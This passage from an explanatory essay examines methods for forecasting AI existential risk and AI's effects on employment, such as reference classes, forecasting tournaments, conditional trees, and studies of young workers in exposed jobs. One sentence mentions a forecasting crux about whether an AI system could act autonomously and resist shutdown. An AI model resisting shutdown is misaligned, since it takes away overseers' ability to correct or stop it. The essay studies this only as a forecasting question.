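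The essay's own estimate is much lower, at 1.6%. It treats the probability of each step as uncertain and covers the whole range of possible products. A single low probability makes the product low, so most combinations give a small risk.

A simpler example with two steps shows where the difference comes from. Each step's true probability is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. The chance that both happen is about 98% in a quarter of cases, about 1% in half of them and 0.01% in the remaining quarter. The risk in a typical case is about 1%, but the average is 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%. The essay reports a geometric mean, which is close to the typical case, and one of its critics thought it overstated how sure anyone could be that this was the right choice. The ordinary average is the natural choice for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because it gives full weight to the cases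 in which the danger is large. The typical value is more useful for deciding what to research, because it suggests that finding out which case we are in would be valuable.

Some forecasters reject the result of their own arithmetic. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a forum writer describes multiplying the probabilities of 11 steps to get about 37.5%, deciding that this was far too high, and applying corrections that brought it down to 3.38%. The corrections changed the answer elevenfold, so the 11 steps explain only part of the 3.38% estimate. A year later, the writer's estimate was 17.42%.

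### Does a good track record help?

If no method is convincing, one could trust the people who have been right before. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included short-term questions partly to identify such people. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how participants did.

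Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
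| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes all depend on how fast language models improved, so together they provide little more evidence than one would. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

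The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did. They seem to have expected more technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

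The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

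The institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about existential risk. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. Superforecasters who accept that they underestimated AI still have a reason to raise their 0.38% estimate for extinction, because participants thought the risk would be over four times as high if AGI arrived by 2070. But the record so far doesn't show whose estimate to prefer. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

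### What happens when opponents work together

The institute next tried to find out why people disagreed. In spring 2023, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts in the subject, and the institute found them through the wider effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project. Over the project's eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for **cruxes**, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

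The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussions. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

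The best crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that an AI system could operate on its own and resist attempts to shut it down. Learning the answer in 2030 would shrink the expected gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether people they respected would have changed their minds by then.

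The groups were much closer about the long run. The institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's 40%. Converting to yearly rates suggests that they disagree partly about when the danger will come:

| Group | Rate per year until 2100 | Rate per year over 1,000 years |
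| --- | --- | --- |
| Worried | 0.29% | 0.05% |
| Sceptics | 0.002% | 0.04% |

The worried participants think the risk is concentrated in this century, while the sceptics expect most of it later. The comparison is imperfect because the long-run question also covers outcomes short of existential catastrophe, whereas for 2100 the institute counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A reader of the report objected that he considers extremely bad outcomes from AI perhaps five times as likely as extinction, so this narrow definition may leave out some of what worries people.

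The two sides also started from different reference classes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The sceptics gave less weight than the worried group to arguments with many logical steps. Because the two sides disagreed about methods, the project didn't give either of them an independent way to settle the dispute.

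### Scoring near-term questions

Finding cruxes is worthwhile even if they close little of the gap, because most public forecasting questions are almost uninformative about long-term risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find more informative questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how their extinction forecast would change depending on whether it happened.

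The score for a question depends on how much its answer is likely to change the forecaster's estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives existential catastrophe a 25% chance. She sees a 20% chance of an encouraging event, such as a breakthrough in AI safety, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate rises to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. If they weren't, she could predict which way her estimate would move and should change it now.

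A standard measure of uncertainty for a probability p is its entropy:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Uncertainty is zero when the probability is 0% or 100%, and highest at 50%. Hers is now 0.562. There is a 20% chance that the answer will lower it to 0.232 and an 80% chance that it will raise it to 0.608, for an average of 0.533. The question is therefore expected to remove 0.029, or about 5% of her uncertainty. A question that removed all of it would be like asking an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. A question gets a low score if it asks about an event that would change her mind completely but has almost no chance of happening.

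Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the websites. Another interview question was whether AI systems would take away ordinary rights, for example by keeping 5% of a country's voters from taking part in an election.

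These results are preliminary because there were only eight raters, and the interviews took a lot of work. The scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, which isn't necessarily how much they should. The trees can show which events to watch, but the forecaster still has to find the starting probability, the 25%, by some other method.

### Why a bet on extinction can't pay out

Prediction markets turn opinions into prices. A contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins an election will sell for about 60 cents when traders think the chance of winning is 60%. Anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by trading, which helps correct it.

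This method doesn't work for human extinction. A contract that pays $1 if everyone dies is worthless, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Its price should be close to zero whether the risk is 0.01% or 50%. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives until 2100 pays out in every case where anyone can collect, so its price depends on the interest rate and hardly at all on the risk. At 3% interest, it would be worth about 11 cents today.

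A bet on extinction can work if the sceptic pays first. She could give a worried person $100 now, and he could repay her with extra interest in ten years if they are both still alive. But if he thinks extinction has a 10% chance of happening within those ten years, he should agree to pay at most about one percentage point a year above the normal interest rate. The risk that he goes bankrupt or disappears could easily matter more than that.

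Prediction markets could pay out after an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, if the exchange and the currency still worked. But few traders want to lock up money for decades. Markets are better suited to questions about the warning signs that conditional trees identify, because those questions resolve sooner.

The 2022 tournament used a different substitute, **reciprocal scoring**, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The method relies on careful forecasters expecting other careful forecasters to get close to the truth. Researchers found that it worked as well as ordinary scoring for questions about the effects of COVID-19 policies, where forecasters had evidence. When there is little evidence, forecasters may score best by guessing what everyone else already believes.

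### Should governments use these numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deriving it from a theory, or relying on a good record of judgement, and that none of these works for AI.

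They don't think we can learn from extinct animals or the industrial revolution whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and lose control of it. There is also no theory like the one for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the rare large ones, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower.

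They object to track records because the usual scores hardly penalise people who overestimate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%, telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the more common Brier score, which uses squared errors.

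This proves less than Narayanan and Kapoor claim, because the test uses so few rare events. A forecaster who never goes below 1% will give that answer to each of 300 independent questions about one-in-a-million events, so he should expect about three of the events to happen. If none does, which would have only a 5% chance if his answers were right, that is good evidence that his small probabilities are too high. Forecasters could run such a test, but it wouldn't show that skill with rare floods or bank failures carries over to superintelligent AI, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger point.

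They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to join the field. Forecasters may also err upwards because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that happens. This can't be much of an incentive when the event is extinction, though, since nobody would be left to calculate the penalty.

They conclude that when a state restricts people's freedom, it owes them reasons they can examine, and that expressing a guess as a percentage doesn't make it such a reason. They accept forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects, which people can check, and want policies that would help even if the risk from AI is negligible. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, repeated the case for a wider audience after Hubinger's statement in September of that year. She also changed his "next decade" to "by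 2030", the same mistake as in the Los Angeles Times summary.

#### The case for giving a number anyway

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that "negligible" is also an estimate, only a vaguer one, and that people interpret such words very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim requires some view of how large the risk is and what affects it, so they still have an estimate, and not giving a number makes it harder to question.

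An example in the reply unintentionally shows the advantage of using numbers. One person puts the risk at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, she would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. If she had said only that the risk was negligible and that an attack would worry her, nobody could have spotted the inconsistency.

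The reply also describes how Metaculus forecasters raised the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. During the same weeks, Foreign Policy and Al Jazeera published articles predicting that Russia would not invade. This is good evidence that numerical forecasts can help people follow a developing crisis, but weaker evidence that they can help with extinction, because wars have precedents and the forecasters learned within weeks whether they were right.

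Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, objected that if the probabilities are unreliable, the risk could be higher than forecasters think as well as lower. This may be the most important objection for policy. A government that picks only policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible should also check how those policies would perform if the risk were 10%.

Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting alone wouldn't solve. Scientists can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, then work out how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as they make them useful. A single p(doom) therefore includes a guess about how companies and governments will respond. To decide on a law, legislators would need two forecasts from the same people, one with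 the law and one without it.

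## How can slow social change be forecast?

Researchers can forecast some slow social changes using payroll records, surveys and job advertisements, which provide new figures every month, whereas forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no past cases to count. However, these data rarely show how much of a change AI caused, so it's hard to predict how far the change will go as AI improves.

### Why more data isn't enough

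Researchers often have no agreed measure of the effect they are looking for. To find out whether AI is changing employment, they must first decide which jobs it could affect, and they have published many competing ratings of jobs' "exposure" to AI. EIG's *All Quiet on the AI Front* uses five measures from four papers to avoid depending on any one of them. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) averages five models for a similar reason.

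AI can also make a once-reliable measure unreliable. Economists have long used job advertisements as a sign of hiring, but generative AI makes advertisements easier to write. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites research suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

People also react to forecasts. If students hear that AI will replace programmers, fewer may study programming, and the number of young programmers could fall even if employers wanted as many as before. A government might respond to the same warning by paying firms to take on trainees, and a forecast that would otherwise have come true would then look mistaken.

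Finally, AI is never the only thing changing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than three years after the pandemic moved much office work into people's homes and eight months after US interest rates began to rise. Working out how much each cause contributed to a change is the **attribution problem**.

### Trends and precedents

The simplest method is to extend the current trend. This requires a consistent series of measurements and a reason to think that whatever drove the trend will continue. The historian Henry Adams based his "law of acceleration" on the rate at which coal output doubled, then extended it to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes him as a forerunner of those who now expect accelerating technology to transform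 humanity.

Even a trend that does continue may level off. The share of people using a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, such as

share at time t = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and m is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. The early part of the curve says little about the ceiling. Suppose 1% of adults use a new AI service in one year and 2% in the next. If use will level off at 20%, the curve gives 3.8% for the third year, and if everyone will eventually use it, the curve gives 4.0%. A survey of 5,000 people has a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so it couldn't tell these apart. Ten years after the first measurement, the two curves reach 20% and 92%.

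The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off, but argues that new ones take over and keep overall progress exponential. Fisher and Severini see such disagreements as disputes about how history works, which technical knowledge of AI can't settle.

Historical analogy instead uses the effects of earlier technologies to forecast those of AI, much as forecasters use reference classes for catastrophes. The earlier technologies need to resemble AI in the ways that matter. Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution compared how the mix of US occupations changed after the arrival of computers (which they dated to 1984), the internet (1996) and ChatGPT (2022). According to Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market — Yet* (2025), the change in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release didn't look much different from the earlier ones. It also resembled the change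 in a period starting in 2016, when there was no comparable breakthrough.

This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval in the job market by mid-2025, but weak evidence about the long run, because computers had also changed little after 33 months and later transformed office work. The analogy would also be misleading if businesses can adopt AI much faster than they adopted computers, as they might, since most already have the hardware they need.

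### Models and scenarios

Economic models start from assumptions about how firms and customers behave and work out the consequences. They can deal with situations that have no precedent, but one uncertain number can reverse the result. For example, suppose AI makes workers in some occupation g times as productive and prices fall in proportion. If ε is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to lower prices, then

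new employment ÷ old employment = g^(ε − 1)

If productivity doubles and the price elasticity of demand, ε, is 0.5, employment falls by 29%. If ε is 1.5, employment rises by 41%, because customers buy so much more that the occupation needs extra workers. Economists call the second case the Jevons paradox. Even a forecaster who knew exactly what AI could do would need to know ε to predict employment. ε may also change as prices fall far below anything customers have seen.

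Daron Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on productivity also comes from multiplying a few numbers. He assumes that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that automating 23% of those will be profitable within ten years, and that doing so saves about 14% of their cost. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade. Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the estimate, and the calculation leaves out products and kinds of work that don't exist yet.

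Scenario planning avoids such numbers. Planners choose a few important uncertainties, describe a future for each combination of outcomes, and ask how their plans would fare in each. The oil company Shell made the method famous by having its managers think through a sharp rise in prices before the 1973 oil crisis. A university planning its courses might consider whether AI will replace junior office staff or assist them, and whether employers will train beginners or expect universities to do it. That gives four futures, and a course that would be useful in all four is a safer choice than one that suits only the most likely one.

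Scenario planning depends on planners imagining the developments that will matter. It doesn't show which future is most likely, and only an outcome outside all the scenarios can prove the set wrong. Detailed scenarios also tend to seem more likely than they are, although each added detail makes a scenario less likely. LEAP gives numerical forecasts conditional on its scenarios, so researchers can at least score the forecasts for whichever scenario occurs.

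### Has AI taken jobs from young workers?

Another approach is to compare people whose work AI could affect with similar people whose work it couldn't. If both groups were following the same trend before AI arrived and nothing else has affected them differently since, any gap that opens between them is due to AI. In the best-known recent example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford call young workers in jobs exposed to AI possible "canaries in the coal mine".

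#### Where the 19% comes from

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. They followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up or do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If there were 100 young workers on each side at the start, there are now 89 and 110, and

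1 − 89/110 ≈ 19%

The 19% is therefore how far exposed jobs fell behind other jobs. The number of young people in exposed jobs fell by only 11%, and nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the other jobs. The calculation assumes that, without AI, the exposed jobs would have grown as fast as the others.

Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, since young workers left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people have the AI model Claude do tasks for them. In occupations where they mostly use it as an assistant, young workers' employment held steady or grew.

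The gap has widened since the first version of the study, but by less than the reported figures of 13% and 19% suggest. The 13% decline in the first version came from a statistical model that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. The 19% comes from a simpler measure, which already showed a gap of 15% in July 2025.

#### What happens when other causes are included

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and checked whether other features of the jobs could explain the difference. The table gives their results for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms they could follow from 2018.

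| What the estimate accounts for | Difference in employment growth since November 2022 |
| --- | --- |
| Exposure to AI only | −17.9 points |
| Also sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Also remote work | −15.2 points |
| Also the share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All of these together | −8.0 points |

Controlling for education halves the gap, while remote work accounts for a little of it and interest rates for almost none. With all three controls included, the standard error is 5.7 points and the 95% interval runs from about −19 to +3, so the data are compatible with no effect of AI exposure.

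But it isn't clear that one should control for education. If jobs that need degrees are suffering for a separate reason, such as schooling lost during the pandemic, ignoring education exaggerates AI's effect. If AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, education is part of how AI harms these jobs, and controlling for it hides some of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the two estimates bound a plausible range. More payroll data wouldn't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

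The jobs most and least exposed to AI were already on different paths before ChatGPT. Young workers in the most exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, but they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 left them below where they were before the boom. A simple return to normal is therefore unlikely to explain the recent decline, but the pandemic gain shows that something other than AI can move the gap by 13 points.

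The size of the gap may be specific to the firms in the sample, which are larger than average. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data. It was only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the interval for that estimate included zero. The two sources' results are close for professional, information and financial services. They differ mostly for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey.

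#### The case for remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that economists have been too quick to blame AI. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Rankings of jobs by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, with software developers near the top of both and construction labourers near the bottom.

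Remote work could plausibly discourage firms from hiring junior staff, who need supervision and learn by watching colleagues. Lambert and Schindler model a firm that hires both junior and senior staff until the cost of recruiting one more equals that person's value to the firm. If recruitment costs are the same for both and a junior is worth 80% as much as a senior, 44% of new hires will be junior. If remote work lowers that value to 65%, the share falls to 39%. These values are illustrative, but the 5-point drop is about the size of the effect in their data.

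In estimates that included only AI exposure, a large difference in exposure (two standard deviations) went with a fall of around 5 points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. Remote work alone gave about the same result. In estimates that included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared.

The correlation between the two explains how this can happen. If both variables are on the same scale, an estimate that leaves out remote work gives approximately

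apparent effect of AI = true effect of AI + 0.77 × true effect of remote work

If AI had no effect and remote work lowered the junior share by 5 points, a study of AI alone would still attribute a fall of about 3.9 points to AI. Likewise, a study of remote work alone could attribute an effect of AI to remote work. Estimating both effects together solves this problem, but the correlation of 0.77 between AI and remote work makes the margin of error for each effect about 1.6 times as wide.

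Timing gives some support to the remote-work explanation. The relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, as the economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Federal Reserve researchers estimate that remote work could account for up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic (Fortune, 2026). The unemployment gap between younger and older workers jumped in 2020 and then closed in jobs that require people to be present, such as nursing, but it never closed in jobs that people can do remotely.

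Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of young people among new hires. They suspect the disagreement comes from differences in the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and defined "junior" by the position and the person's work history, while the ADP analysis used age.

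Among jobs that are hard to do from home, young workers' employment also grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist. This is the best evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation. Lambert and Schindler don't claim to rule out large effects of AI. Their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, which wouldn't change if AI reduced both equally.

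#### The class of 2026

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI on recent graduates' unemployment in the US in June, July and August 2026. They chose that summer because it might be the first in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the unemployment rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly that summer either.

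The unemployment rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, higher than a year earlier but within the normal range, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, a Greek account of a Washington Post report. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

This result is compatible with the Stanford one. If a graduate can't find a programming job and becomes a shop manager instead, employment in exposed occupations falls but unemployment doesn't rise. The survey behind the unemployment figures is also too small to detect modest changes among young people in particular occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried a similar analysis with it and found mostly noise.

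Other evidence is just as mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the US that found no clear link between AI and overall employment. It also describes a study of one freelance platform, where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. AI has probably reduced the hiring of some young people, but the effect could be anywhere from slight to most of the Stanford gap.

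#### What this means for a forecast

The forecast depends on what is causing the Stanford gap, which grew by 4 points in 11 months. At that pace, it would reach about 36% by mid-2030. That is a reasonable guess if AI is responsible and keeps improving. If remote work is responsible, the gap should shrink as firms learn to train people at a distance, however capable AI becomes. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen make no forecast in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), and write that they don't know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

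They count the gap's steady growth as a reason to suspect AI, since interest rates peaked long ago. But a single lasting drop in hiring would also widen the gap for several years, because workers stay in the 22–25 age group for only four years. If firms cut their intake by a fifth in 2022 and never cut it again, the group would shrink a little each year until about 2026, as smaller intakes replaced larger ones. Growth up to June 2026 could therefore come from either a one-time shock or a cause that is getting stronger. Growth through 2027 and 2028 would be much better evidence for AI, and the Stanford team plans to publish new figures every month.

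### How accurate have social forecasts been?

In a study published in 2023, the Forecasting Collaborative, a group led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, tested how well social scientists could forecast the kind of change they study. In the first of two tournaments, 86 teams received past data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the US, and made monthly forecasts for the following year. Six months later, 120 teams entered a second tournament, in which earlier participants could update their forecasts.

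On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that the latest value will persist or that a straight-line trend will continue. They also did not beat the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, came from several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

These measures change slowly, so a forecast of no change is hard to beat over a single year. That year also began in the first months of the pandemic, when experts had reason to expect upheavals that mostly didn't show up in the data. The tournaments don't show that expertise is useless for forecasting over 20 years, but they give no evidence that it helps. The short-term questions in the 2022 tournament on existential risk had a similar result.

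#### The 47% of jobs at risk

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and other machine-learning researchers judged whether 70 occupations could be automated. A statistical model then used features of those jobs, such as how much originality or manual dexterity they require, to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high risk if its probability was above 70%.

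Mass unemployment didn't follow. US employers have added more than 20 million jobs since 2013, and the unemployment rate has fallen from over 7% to the 4.2% that Fortune reported for spring 2026. But Frey and Osborne estimated what machines would be able to do, not how many people would have jobs. Their longest horizon also runs to 2033, so even the technical claim can't yet be judged wrong.

Their ranking of occupations has held up less well than the headline figure. They gave construction labourers an 88% probability of automation and developers of software applications about 4%, almost the reverse of Lambert and Schindler's ranking by exposure to generative AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* finds that models since 2021 show the same reversal more generally, rating physical jobs as less exposed and investigative and artistic jobs as more exposed. Exposure to generative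 AI isn't the same as being replaceable by any machine, and robots may yet replace construction labourers. Still, a student who used the 2013 list to avoid automation could have chosen a job in which young people's employment has since fallen.

### What short political questions can test

Slow political change is easier to study if researchers divide it into events that will or won't happen within months. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor the health of US democracy, has done this. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts from political experts beside those from the forecasting website Metaculus and three AI systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. It includes the AI systems' written reasoning, so readers can check whether a probability is based on a misunderstanding.

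The comparison isn't fair yet. The experts answered yes-or-no questions about only six main events. Mantic produced its forecasts on 16 June, the experts had until 27 July, and the Metaculus figures date from 11 August, so Metaculus users had eight more weeks of news than Mantic. Bright Line Watch doesn't report accuracy scores for this comparison, but it does publish a version of the experts' forecasts corrected for pessimism. Such corrections are one of the main benefits of short-term questions, because a group can learn that it is too pessimistic only once some of its forecasts can be checked.

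Six events are far too few to rank the forecasters. Suppose each event truly has a 30% chance, and one forecaster always says 30% while another always says 40%. Each result favours the better forecaster by an average of

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) ≈ 0.022

on a logarithmic scale. After six independent events, the evidence in her favour would typically be only about 1.1 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take around 140 events.

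A good score on such questions would also be weak evidence that a forecaster can predict whether the US will be a democracy in 2040. People can be good at predicting how a court will rule next month without knowing how a decade of such rulings would change the country. Short-term questions are most useful for long-run forecasting when someone has first worked out which events should change the long-run forecast, as researchers have done for extinction using conditional trees.

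### How good are AI forecasters?

By July 2026, the best AI systems were close to the best human forecasters on short-run questions. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans came first and second in the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, and Preseen's AI system came third. Luck plays a large part in these contests. Partway through the summer contest, Preseen's system was around 40th, and only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Metaculus forecasters gave an AI system a 15% chance of winning the summer contest and a 95% chance of winning one of the contests before 2030.

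Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* is more sceptical. ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's test comparing AI systems with superforecasters. The median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expects AI to pass the superforecasters' score by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does. But many respondents doubted that this would mean much. That score comes from a single exercise in 2024, many questions are about weather, sport and financial data, and the organisers test so many AI systems that one may eventually pass by chance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but these criticisms are fair.

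AI forecasts are cheap, which could help with forecasting slow social change. In a test described in the blog post, FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 to read its sources and estimate a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. A researcher could ask FutureSearch's system about twenty thresholds and five dates for less than a human team would charge for one forecast.

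The agreement about colds doesn't show that 7% is right. The two systems were probably trained on many of the same web pages, and nobody will know the answer until 2040. Astral Codex Ten concedes that there is little evidence about how well AI systems forecast long-term changes across a whole society. The blogger also rejected their forecasts on a subject he cared about, a US–China treaty to slow AI with technical checks on data centres. The systems put the chance of one at 1% and 2.2%, and he decided that the question was outside the range they are good at. He may be right, but without a record to check, anyone could dismiss an unwelcome forecast for the same reason.

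Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to ignore probabilities of AI catastrophe, predict that AI will never do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think much of the remaining error comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. Forecasting contests over the next year or two should test this. Even if they are wrong, a better forecaster would face the attribution problem. An AI system could predict next year's Stanford figure perfectly by extending the trend, without identifying whether AI or remote work caused it.

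### The methods side by side

The table compares what each method can do to forecast slow social change and catastrophe. Most work better for social change, where errors can show up within a few years. Their results for catastrophe are either indirect or impossible to check in time.

| Method | Slow social change | AI catastrophe | Horizon | How an error would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
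| Trend extrapolation | Future levels of anything with a consistent record, such as employment | Only things that affect the risk, such as AI capabilities | Months to a few years | New figures depart from the trend |
| Historical analogy and reference classes | The rough speed and size of a change | A starting probability, which can vary a thousandfold with the class chosen | Decades | Change arrives much faster or slower than in past cases; a catastrophe that doesn't happen proves little |
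| Economic models | Direction and size of effects on jobs, wages and growth, given the assumptions | Little beyond the incentives to build or restrain dangerous systems | Years to decades | Prices, productivity or employment differ from the model's results |
| Comparing exposed and unexposed groups | Differences that have already appeared | Nothing, because a worldwide disaster has no comparison group | The past; any forecast needs a further assumption | The gap disappears in other data or once other causes are included |
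| Scenario planning | Futures to prepare for, without probabilities | The same | Any | Something important happens that no scenario included |
| Judgement of experts, superforecasters or AI systems | Probabilities for defined events and thresholds | Probabilities based on little evidence | Tested up to a few years; untested over decades | Poor scores over many resolved questions, which are available only for short horizons |
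| Conditional trees | Early events that should change a long-run forecast | The same | Events within about five years, outcomes by 2100 | The events happen and forecasters don't change their minds as they said they would |

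## Can slow social change itself end in catastrophe?

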